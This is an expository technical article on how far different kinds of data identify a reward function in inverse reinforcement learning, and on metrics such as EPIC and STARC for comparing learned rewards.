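| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Values on impossible transitions | Comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives the reward for that step. |
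| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; unreachable transitions | Error rates give differences between returns, so a constant added to every return has no effect. |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling and impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Each choice shows only which return is larger. |
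| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with the same potential in all starting states, positive scaling and unreachable transitions; the full extent is an open question | Each choice shows only which return is larger, and there is no empty trajectory to mark zero. |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; positive scaling; unreachable transitions | Choices between gambles determine returns up to a positive scale and a constant. |

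A transition is unreachable if no run from a starting state can include it. The table applies when the observer knows the transition dynamics, the discount factor and $\beta$, and the agent or rater behaves as described.

### Looking up the two-state world

Suppose the true reward in the two-state world is reward A and the process can start in either state. The candidates are A doubled, A with 3 added to every reward, reward B (the shaped version of A) and the arrival reward.

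| Unlimited data | Doubled A | A plus 3 | Reward B | Arrival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, returns, Q-function or noisy comparisons of fragments | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | ruled out | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy | ruled out | possible | possible | ruled out |
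| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories, or lotteries | possible | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| All optimal actions | possible | possible | possible | possible |

Some of these entries depend on where the process starts. If it always starts on the left, where the potential for reward B is zero, every full trajectory has the same return under A and B. Neither exact returns nor comparisons of full trajectories can then distinguish the two rewards.

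The starting state matters even more when the observer sees an optimal agent's trajectories instead of its whole policy. If the process always starts on the right, the agent stays there and the observer never finds out what it would do on the left. Suppose the designer had also given a reward of 1.9 for staying on the left. The left would then be worth 3.8, but going there would be worth only $0.5\times3.8=1.9$, less than the 2 for staying put, so the agent would still never leave the right. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in unvisited states can take any values that don't make a detour worthwhile. A Boltzmann-rational agent has some chance of taking any action in each state, so its trajectories eventually cover every reachable state.

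The table's entry for the optimal policy assumes that the agent sometimes takes each of the optimal actions and that it breaks ties without using the reward any further. Without the second assumption, an agent could in principle encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it picks one of two tied actions.

Two kinds of data can complement each other. In the earlier example where moving right sometimes fails, Q-values can't separate the reward for success from the equivalent reward for failure, but returns can, because the two rewards give individual runs different totals. Q-values reveal potential shaping, which returns can miss. An observer with both needs to consider only the rewards consistent with both. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces ambiguity when neither source's class lies inside the other's, but they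 find that most sources have similar ambiguities in a single environment.

Someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment can get one from any kind of data in the first table except noiseless comparisons, at least for the states the data covers.

### Any value function fits an entropy-maximising policy

The entry for entropy-maximising policies can be derived in a few lines. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that maximises

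$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H_t\right)\right],$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's choice at step $t$. If the actions open to it have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the entropy is

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

It is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a state and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness and plays the role of $1/\beta$. The best policy for this agent satisfies

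$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}.$$

These equations resemble Bellman's, with a smooth function in place of the maximum, and $V$ is called the soft value function. Taking the logarithm of the policy and rearranging gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

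An observer who has watched the agent for long enough knows the first term on the right. The other two depend on the value function, and the question is whether the policy restricts it. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues says that it does not. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and define

$$R_v(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

Then $R_v$ is the only reward function that has both $\pi$ as its entropy-maximising policy and $v$ as its soft value function.

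To prove this, put $R_v$ and $v$ into the equation for the soft value:

$$\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{R_v(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]}{\lambda}\right)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that each application of this equation multiplies the distance between any two candidate solutions by at most the discount factor, so there is only one solution. Therefore $v$ is the soft value function of $R_v$, and the formula for the policy gives back $\pi$. No other reward has the same policy and value function, because the rearranged equation determines $R$ from those two.

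Any two rewards in this family differ by $(v-w)(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[(v-w)(s')]$ for some $v$ and $w$. This is potential shaping with potential $w-v$, averaged over next states. If the reward may also depend on the next state, two rewards in the family can differ by redistribution too, and the result agrees with the table.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent probabilities per state, or $n(k-1)$ in all, which leaves $n$ numbers free, one for the value of each state. In the two-state world, the reward has four numbers, the policy supplies two, and the values of the left and right states remain free.

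With reward A and $\lambda=1$, the soft values are about 1.76 on the left and 2.46 on the right. The agent stays 41 per cent of the time when it is on the left and leaves 21 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The table below applies the formula to these probabilities with three choices of $v$.

| State | Action | Probability | $v$ = 0, 0 | $v$ = 1.76, 2.46 | $v$ = 1.76, 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
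| left | stay | 0.41 | −0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| left | move | 0.59 | −0.53 | 0 | 1 |
| right | stay | 0.79 | −0.23 | 1 | 0 |
| right | move | 0.21 | −1.58 | 0 | −2 |

The second choice gives reward A and the third gives reward B. No amount of data on this agent could favour A, B or any other pair of values.

### The log of the policy as a reward

The first choice, $v=0$, gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the log of the policy, scaled by $\lambda$, is itself a member of the class. The average of this reward under the policy is $-\lambda H$, which the entropy bonus exactly cancels. Every state is therefore worth zero, and the agent can choose its actions by the immediate rewards alone. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this reward "myopic" for that reason.

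The log policy reveals very little about the designer's objective. In the example, it consists of four negative numbers with no obvious meaning. It is useful for comparing policies, however, because it gives the correct difference in expected return between any two of them, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. With both starting states equally likely, the policy of moving when left and staying when right scores −0.61 under the log policy, and always staying scores −1.11. The difference is 0.5, the same as under reward A, where the two policies score 1.5 and 1.

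This works only with the discount factor and transition dynamics the agent was acting under. If the discount factor dropped to zero, reward A would make both actions on the left equally good, but the log policy would still make moving better by 0.35. The agent preferred moving because of the reward it expected later, and the log policy counts that expected reward as immediate.

Some learning methods implicitly return the log policy, or something close to it. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic. Kang analyses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2017 that trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. If transitions are deterministic and training succeeds perfectly, the score the classifier learns is exactly the log of the expert's policy. Counting how often the expert takes each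 action could give the same numbers. Splitting them into a reward and a potential requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

One would expect a rater who never makes mistakes to be more informative than one who does. With unlimited data, the opposite is true under the Boltzmann model. The formula for noisy comparisons can be solved for the difference in returns:

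$$G_2-G_1=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose a rater with $\beta=1$ repeatedly compares staying on the right forever, which has a return of 2 under reward A, with moving left and staying there, which has a return of 0. The rater prefers the first trajectory 88 per cent of the time. If the true reward were A doubled, the returns would be 4 and 0, and the rater would prefer the first trajectory 98 per cent of the time. A noiseless rater would choose it every time in both cases.

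Comparisons of fragments reveal more about the reward, because an empty fragment has a return of zero. The rater prefers a single step of staying on the right to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, and $\log(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1, which is the reward for that step. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the reward function, except its values for steps that can never occur.

Noiseless comparisons reveal the order of rewards but not their sizes, which matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, after which all rewards are zero. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives either a prize or nothing, with equal chances. If the prize is 3, the risky action is worth 1.5 on average and is better than the safe one. If the prize is 1.5, the risky action is worth only 0.75 and is worse. A noiseless rater ranks the prize above the safe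 reward and the safe reward above nothing in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the rankings which action is optimal. This makes noiseless comparisons the exception among these kinds of data, because they don't always identify an optimal policy.

Asking the noiseless rater about lotteries solves this problem. A rater who prefers the safe reward to an even chance of the prize must value the prize at less than 2. By varying the odds, an observer can measure every return relative to two reference points, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, leaving only the zero point and the unit unknown.

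In some environments, noiseless comparisons also reveal the relative sizes of rewards. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which have rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice has the same return as taking the second once. The rater's indifference between them determines the ratio of the two rewards, so only positive scaling remains undetermined. How much a noiseless order leaves undetermined therefore depends on which ties and near-ties the environment can produce.

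The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the kind of noise. If a rater picks the worse trajectory 10 per cent of the time regardless of how much worse it is, the error rate carries no information about the size of the difference, and even unlimited data reveal only the order. If the errors follow the Boltzmann formula but $\beta$ is unknown, doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities, so the data can't determine the reward's scale. If $\beta$ is large, the information exists in principle, but errors are too rare to reveal it in practice. With $\beta=10$, the rater in the example would make a mistake about twice in a billion comparisons. These conditions matter in practice because the Boltzmann formula is also the standard model for the comparisons used to train language models.

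### Why optimal behaviour reveals less than imperfect behaviour

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. From watching an optimal agent, an observer learns only that staying on the left and leaving the right are each worse than the alternative. Cao and colleagues give a simple recipe for a reward that produces this behavior: assign a positive amount to the optimal action in each state and zero to the others. The recipe works if the amount is the same in every state. It can fail otherwise, since an agent that receives 100 for moving right and 0.01 for staying there would shuttle back and forth.

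A Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta=1$ stays on the left 38 per cent of the time and leaves the right 18 per cent of the time. The more frequent action in each state is the optimal one, so the observer can recover the penalty for the other action from the log of the ratio of their probabilities. This gives $\log(0.38/0.62) \approx -0.5$ for staying on the left and $\log(0.18/0.82) \approx -1.5$ for leaving the right. These are the optimal advantages under reward A, and they rule out the arrival reward, under which both would be −1.

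In theory, the agent's behaviour determines both penalties however close to perfect it gets, but its mistakes become too rare to observe. With $\beta=20$, the agent stays on the left about once in 22,000 visits and leaves the right about once in ten trillion. A realistic amount of data would give a fair estimate of the first penalty but only a lower limit on the second. The table describes what unlimited data can settle, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how much one can learn from a data set of a given size.

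The inferred penalties are also only as accurate as the assumed noise model. Suppose the agent knows the best action but picks at random one time in ten, so that it makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time in both states. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ will infer a penalty of 2.94 for both mistakes, although the true penalties are 0.5 and 1.5. The observer will still identify the best actions correctly, but will misjudge the relative value of imperfect policies.

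Confusing the two noisy models in the table has a similar effect. Their rewards have the same equivalence classes, but the models can lead from the same behaviour to different classes. The entropy-maximising agent stays on the left 41 per cent of the time and leaves the right 21 per cent of the time. Applying the Boltzmann-rational formula to these figures gives penalties of 0.35 and 1.35 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. The results differ because the entropy-maximising agent takes its own future random actions into account, which reduces the difference in value between being on the left and being on the right.

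### The same result in econometrics

Economists reached this conclusion earlier, using a different explanation for imperfect behaviour. In dynamic discrete choice, a person always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock only that person can see. A worker may take a longer route home because of an errand the economist doesn't know about. The standard model draws the shocks independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right.

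Kang proves that this model and the entropy-maximising one are equivalent. If each action's Q-value receives a Gumbel shock of unit scale and zero mean, the expected maximum is $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the soft value for $\lambda=1$. The probability that an action has the highest value after the shocks equals its probability under the entropy-maximising policy. The two models therefore produce the same distribution of states and actions, so we cannot tell from any record of them whether somebody likes variety or has hidden reasons.

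Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published the identification result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. As Kang restates it, two payoff functions lead to the same choice probabilities, under the same dynamics and discount factor, if and only if they differ by a potential-shaping term averaged over next states. Cao and colleagues found the same class for entropy-maximising agents nearly two decades later.

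Economists usually go on to pick one member of the class by fixing the payoff of an anchor action in each state, often at zero. Once the anchor payoff is zero, the soft value satisfies

$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s),$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor action and $s'$ is the state that follows it. The observer can solve this equation from the choice probabilities and the dynamics, and then calculate every other payoff.

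In the two-state world, one economist assumes that staying put earns zero reward in either state. The equation then becomes $V=0.5V+0.88$ on the left, which gives 1.76, and $V=0.5V+0.23$ on the right, which gives 0.46. These are the values that produced reward B. Another economist assumes that every step ending on the left earns zero reward, and gets reward A. Both rewards fit the behaviour perfectly. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can describe. But for someone trying to find out what a designer rewarded, it is a substantive assumption that they can't check against the data. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. This can draw on real information, such as rewards recorded while another agent was acting.

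### Continuous states and actions

The proofs so far assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's position or a patient's blood pressure can vary continuously. Van der Laan and colleagues allow general state spaces but keep the number of actions finite. They find the same class, with one free function of the state, if rewards are bounded and the agent takes every action with at least some minimum probability.

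Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow the actions to be continuous as well, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes to state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. These pairs are the continuous counterpart of unreachable transitions. With continuous actions, any single action has probability zero, so its reward could be changed arbitrarily without affecting the data. The potential may vary from step to step but has to be zero after the last one, as in the episodic tasks discussed earlier.

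### Agents that discount in other ways

All of these results assume exponential discounting, meaning a constant discount factor. Evidence from the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A simple version gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+t)$, so the first step of delay halves its value, but the second reduces the remaining value by only a third. People who discount this way can change their minds as a reward approaches.

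Suppose that somebody has nothing to decide on Monday but must choose on Tuesday between a smaller reward that day and a larger one on Wednesday. Consider two possible reward functions:

| Rewards | Values on Tuesday | Values on Monday | Best plan on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 on Tuesday or 2 on Wednesday | 1.5 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.67 | take Tuesday's |
| 3.5 on Tuesday or 6 on Wednesday | 3.5 and 3 | 1.75 and 2 | wait for Wednesday's |

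On Tuesday, the early reward is worth 0.5 more than the later one under both reward functions. A person who chooses with Boltzmann noise and $\beta=1$ will therefore take it 62 per cent of the time under either function, so even unlimited observations of Tuesday's choice can't separate the two. But the best plan as judged from Monday differs between them. Someone who takes the early reward is carrying out that plan under the first function and giving in to temptation under the second. This difference couldn't arise with exponential discounting, because moving both rewards a day further away would shrink their values by the same factor.

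Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2025 that the problem is general. If an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour usually contains too little information about the reward to identify the optimal policy, even in the environment where the observer collected the data. Noisy demonstrations from an exponential discounter always contain enough. Before relying on the table, an observer therefore needs some reason to think that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, and needs to know the discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the discount factor can't be identified from choices without further assumptions or data.

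## Checking whether two rewards express the same objective

An observer who has reconstructed a reward will often want to compare it with another, such as one a colleague inferred from different data or one a suspected designer has used before. The two will almost never be identical, so the observer needs to check whether they differ only in ways that leave the policy ordering unchanged and, if not, how much harm the other differences could do. Here, two rewards express "the same objective" if they order policies the same way. Their designers may still want different things, as in the example of the parked robot and the door.

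### Raw differences

The Euclidean, or $L_2$, distance between two rewards is an unreliable test of whether they express the same objective. It is calculated by squaring the difference between the rewards on each possible transition, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose reward C gives 1 for moving right, −0.6 for leaving the right and 0 for staying in either state. Reward A is then 1.54 from reward C and 2.45 from reward B, even though B is a shaped version of A that ranks all policies the same way and C ranks them differently. Two rewards can also be close together and rank policies in opposite orders, as with one per cent of reward A and minus one per cent of reward A, which are only 0.02 apart. Skalse criticises earlier work by Hong and colleagues on errors in inverse reinforcement learning for using this distance.

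Another approach is to train an agent on the inferred reward and see how it behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because training may fail even if the reward is right, and the agent may behave well even if the reward is wrong. Suppose a user ranks three states, and the inferred reward swaps the last two. The agent still goes to the user's first choice, but if that state later becomes unreachable, it goes to the user's last choice.

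### The same optimum with a different ordering

Rewards A and C have the same optimal policy, which is to move when in the left state and stay when in the right state. With both starting states equally likely, the four deterministic policies score as follows.

| Policy | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| move when left, stay when right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
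| always move | 0 | −1 | 0.4 |
| stay when left, move when right | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |

Under A, always staying is better than always moving, and under C it is worse.

The starting distribution affects which policies the two rewards disagree about. If the process always starts on the right, both rewards rank always staying above always moving. But A then gives 0 both to always moving and to moving left and staying there, while C gives −0.13 to always moving and −0.6 to moving left and staying there. Skalse proves that in an environment where every state is reachable, two rewards order policies the same way if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. Any other difference makes them disagree about some pair of policies, wherever the process starts.

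As a safety condition, requiring two rewards to be "unhackable" is almost as strict as requiring them to order policies the same way. Skalse calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy increases one while decreasing the other. In chess, a reward for capturing material and a reward for winning fail this condition, because an agent can capture more pieces while losing more games. The definition allows one reward to score two policies equally where the other does not, but Skalse proves that two unhackable rewards order policies the same way unless one of them gives every policy the same score.

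Someone who only wants an optimal agent in the same environment can treat two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) includes a measure for this purpose. It is zero for any such pair, so the distance between A and C would be zero.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", measures how differently two rewards order policies. It first removes the effects of shaping and redistribution, then removes scale, and finally measures the distance between the resulting rewards.

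A canonicalisation function $c$ performs the first step. It takes a reward and returns a reward, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

- It is linear.
- $c(R)$ differs from $R$ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution.
- $c(R_1)=c(R_2)$ exactly when $R_1$ and $R_2$ differ only by those two changes.

In the two-state world, one way to do this is to choose a potential that makes both rewards for staying zero. Write $L$ and $R$ for the left and right states and $r$ for the reward. After shaping, staying on the left gives $r(L,\text{stay})-0.5\,\Phi(L)$, so the potential on the left has to be $2r(L,\text{stay})$. Likewise, the potential on the right has to be $2r(R,\text{stay})$. The two rewards for moving then become

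$$x = r(L,\text{move})+r(R,\text{stay})-2r(L,\text{stay}),$$
$$y = r(R,\text{move})+r(L,\text{stay})-2r(R,\text{stay}).$$

Rewards A and B both give $(1,-2)$, reward C gives $(1,-0.6)$, and the arrival reward gives $(2,-2)$. Only the two numbers in each pair can affect the ordering, which matches the earlier count of what a noisy policy reveals.

The same coordinates come from a method that works in any environment, which Skalse and colleagues call value-adjusted levelling. Fix a policy $\pi$, compute its values under the reward in question, and replace each reward with the policy's advantage:

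$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathrm{Adv}^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s).$$

Redistribution and shaping do not change the advantage, so rewards that differ only in these ways have the same levelled form. If $\pi$ is the policy that always stays, the levelled reward is 0 for staying, $x$ for moving right and $y$ for moving left. Levelling reward A with this policy produces reward B.

The policy must be the same for every reward being compared. Optimal advantages would not work because the optimal policy changes with the reward, which would make the function nonlinear.

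The second step divides each pair by its length, $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$. Reward A becomes $(0.45,-0.89)$ and reward C becomes $(0.86,-0.51)$. A reward that is zero after the first step stays zero. The third step takes half the Euclidean distance between the normalised pairs, which is about 0.28 for A and C. Halving makes the result range from 0 for the same ordering to 1 for opposite orderings.

Levelling depends on an arbitrary choice of policy. An alternative is to pick the reward with the smallest $L_2$ norm (Euclidean length) from all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution. There is always exactly one such reward. For reward A, it gives −0.2 for staying left, −0.1 for moving right, 0.7 for staying right and −0.4 for moving left. Skalse uses this minimal-norm version as the standard metric in theoretical work, but it requires too much computation for large experiments.

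| Pair | Raw distance | Distance after levelling with "always stay" | Distance with minimal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and doubled A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A and arrival reward | 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 1% of A and −1% of A | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns have zeros in the same places, but their other distances differ. A distance of 0.28 therefore means little unless you know how the rewards were canonicalised.

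### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose that somebody switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ scores the second at least as highly. If $R_1$ is the true reward, the regret is $J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)$, the return this person loses by trusting $R_2$. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all rewards and all such switches,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2).$$

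The bracket is the range of returns that policies can achieve under the true reward, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that range. A distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least $L$ times the range times the distance. Completeness also requires the distance to be zero if each reward gives all policies the same score. A small distance rules out a large loss if the distance is sound, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible if it is also complete.

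Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

The two-state world shows why. For each policy, let $p$ be the expected discounted number of moves out of the left state and $q$ the number out of the right state. Once staying gives zero reward, the policy's score is $px+qy$. Each policy is then a point $(p,q)$ in a plane, and each reward is a direction $(x,y)$. A reward ranks policies by how far they lie along its direction. The policies fill a four-sided region with corners at $(0.5,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0.5)$, which are the four deterministic policies in the order of the earlier table. If two rewards have different directions, some change of policy within the region raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. A wider angle between the directions allows a larger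 loss, and the STARC distance measures that angle up to constant factors.

The constants can be large. For example, a policy might stay on the right and move from the left two-thirds of the time. Under reward C, it scores 0.4, the same as always moving. Under reward A, it scores 1.4 and always moving scores 0, out of a range of 1.5. Switching from this policy to always moving therefore makes no difference under C but loses 93 per cent of the range under A, even though the two rewards have the same optimum and are 0.28 apart. In this world, $U$ has to be at least 3.3 for the levelled distance. The guarantee is useful when distances are close to zero, but a distance of 0.28 still allows a large loss.

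### EPIC and the transitions that never happen

STARC builds on an earlier distance by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, which they call EPIC, for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison". EPIC also canonicalises first. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving $s$ when the action and the next state are independent draws from chosen distributions, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over the same distribution of states. The canonical reward is

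$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\bar m.$$

If shaping raises the potential of $s$, the first term falls and $-m(s)$ rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

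The formula doesn't use the transition dynamics. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because transitions that are impossible in training may become possible in deployment. Their example compares two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, the two rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent can slip, the optimal policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid the penalty for falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

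Someone interested in only one known environment may find this sensitivity unhelpful. Reward A can naturally be written as a rule that gives 1 for choosing to stay on the right, or as one that gives 1 for choosing to stay on the right and ending up there. Staying never fails in the two-state world, so the two rules always give the same reward. Yet their EPIC distance is 0.40 with uniform distributions over all eight combinations of state, action and next state. It is still 0.16 with a coverage distribution that includes only the four possible transitions, because the canonicalisation step averages over the impossible ones. Any STARC metric for this world gives a distance of zero between the two rules.

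Two different rewards can rank policies the same way in every environment. Suppose that only one action in one state ever earns a reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to the first of two states and 0.1 if it leads to the second, and another function swaps the two amounts. Whatever the dynamics, both functions rank policies by how early and how often the policies take that action. Skalse and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between such rewards is still positive, so EPIC is not complete.

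EPIC isn't sound in their sense either. Suppose one reward is 1 per cent of A and the other is minus 1 per cent of A, with 1 added to both for the impossible transition of staying left and landing right. Their orderings are still opposite, but the shared term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance with uniform distributions is about 0.01.

Gleave and colleagues do prove an upper bound on regret between optimal policies:

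$$J_1(\pi_1^*)-J_1(\pi_2^*)\le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $K$ is larger the worse the coverage distribution covers the transitions those policies make. This doesn't contradict the example, because the bound scales with the size of the reward and not with the range of achievable returns. The size in the example is about 1 and the range is 0.015, so the bound permits a loss of everything at stake. Gleave and colleagues also note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, for instance, they treat all policies as equally good.

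In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Blake Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. They propose DARD, which draws next states from the transition dynamics to try to exclude impossible transitions from the comparison. Such transitions can still affect the result, because one of DARD's terms can combine a starting state with a next state that the agent can't reach from there. The paper gives no regret bound.

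### How well the distances predict regret

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards from synthetic data by four methods, measured each reward's distance from the true one, and then trained new agents on each. They also trained agents in a second maze with the wall moved. The coverage distribution came from an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two. They used the true reward to calculate returns, which they averaged over nine training runs. Higher returns are better.

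| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
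| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, EPIC clearly separates the two good ones from the two bad ones, including for the second maze. It isn't reliable for finer distinctions. In the second maze, preference comparisons did better than regression and even the true reward, presumably because of noise in training. The agents trained alongside the adversarial rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze, close to the best, so watching them would not have revealed that their rewards were bad for training a new agent.

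Skalse and colleagues tested many more rewards in much smaller environments, which they generated randomly with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Random rewards are nearly always far apart, so the researchers also interpolated between them to get close pairs, for a total of 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each reward and measured how much return it lost under the other reward, as a share of the achievable range. They averaged the two losses to get the regret, then correlated it with 223 measures, nearly all of them combinations of a canonicalisation, a normalisation and a distance. The results below use the $L_2$ norm, and the levelling uses a uniformly random policy.

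| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.30 |
| Levelling without normalisation | 0.15 |
| Normalisation without canonicalisation | 0.62 |
| EPIC | 0.78 |
| DARD | 0.78 |
| Levelling and normalisation (STARC) | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement over raw distance comes from normalisation, but levelling adds a good deal once normalisation has removed differences in scale. Switching from $L_2$ to $L_1$, which sums absolute differences instead of squared ones, raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. The highest correlation, 0.88, came from a measure that removed shaping but not redistribution and weighted each transition by its probability. This measure is not strictly a STARC metric. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting has much the same effect as removing redistribution, since it gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little.

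The experiment measured regret only between optimal policies, which is a narrower test than the one in the theory. Rewards A and C would have had zero regret in it. A distance that tracks the whole ordering of policies can't correlate perfectly with this measure, so the correlation of 0.86 may understate how well STARC tracks that ordering.

### Coverage, estimates and unknown dynamics

The deliberately misleading Mirage reward in the maze experiment matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random agent rarely went there and the expert almost never did, so Mirage looked nearly equivalent to the true reward under either coverage distribution. Mixing the two revealed the difference, because the expert's moves got the agent round the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path. Gleave and colleagues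 recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Leaving out impossible ones also tightens their regret bound. Even so, any method that treats the reward as a black box can detect differences only on the transitions it samples.

Equivalent rewards can also look different when transitions are missing from the sample. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, generated 1,000 random shapings of the same constant reward in a world with eight states and one action. EPIC's canonical value for a given transition should have been the same each time. Its standard deviation was 0 when the sample included every transition, but rose to 2.84 when a third were missing and to 7.36 when 77 per cent were. Large gaps are normal. For example, on a ten-by-ten grid with moves only to neighbouring cells, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions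 can occur. Their own distance, SRRD, averages over the transitions in the sample and adds terms to cancel the leftover potentials. It was more stable than EPIC in this test and did better than EPIC and DARD in their experiments with sparse data.

STARC metrics depend on the dynamics, which an observer may not know. Levelling requires only sample transitions and an estimate of one fixed policy's value function, so anyone who can run the environment can approximate it. To compare rewards for a new environment, they can sample transitions from the new environment. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating values in a large environment can take about as much work as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

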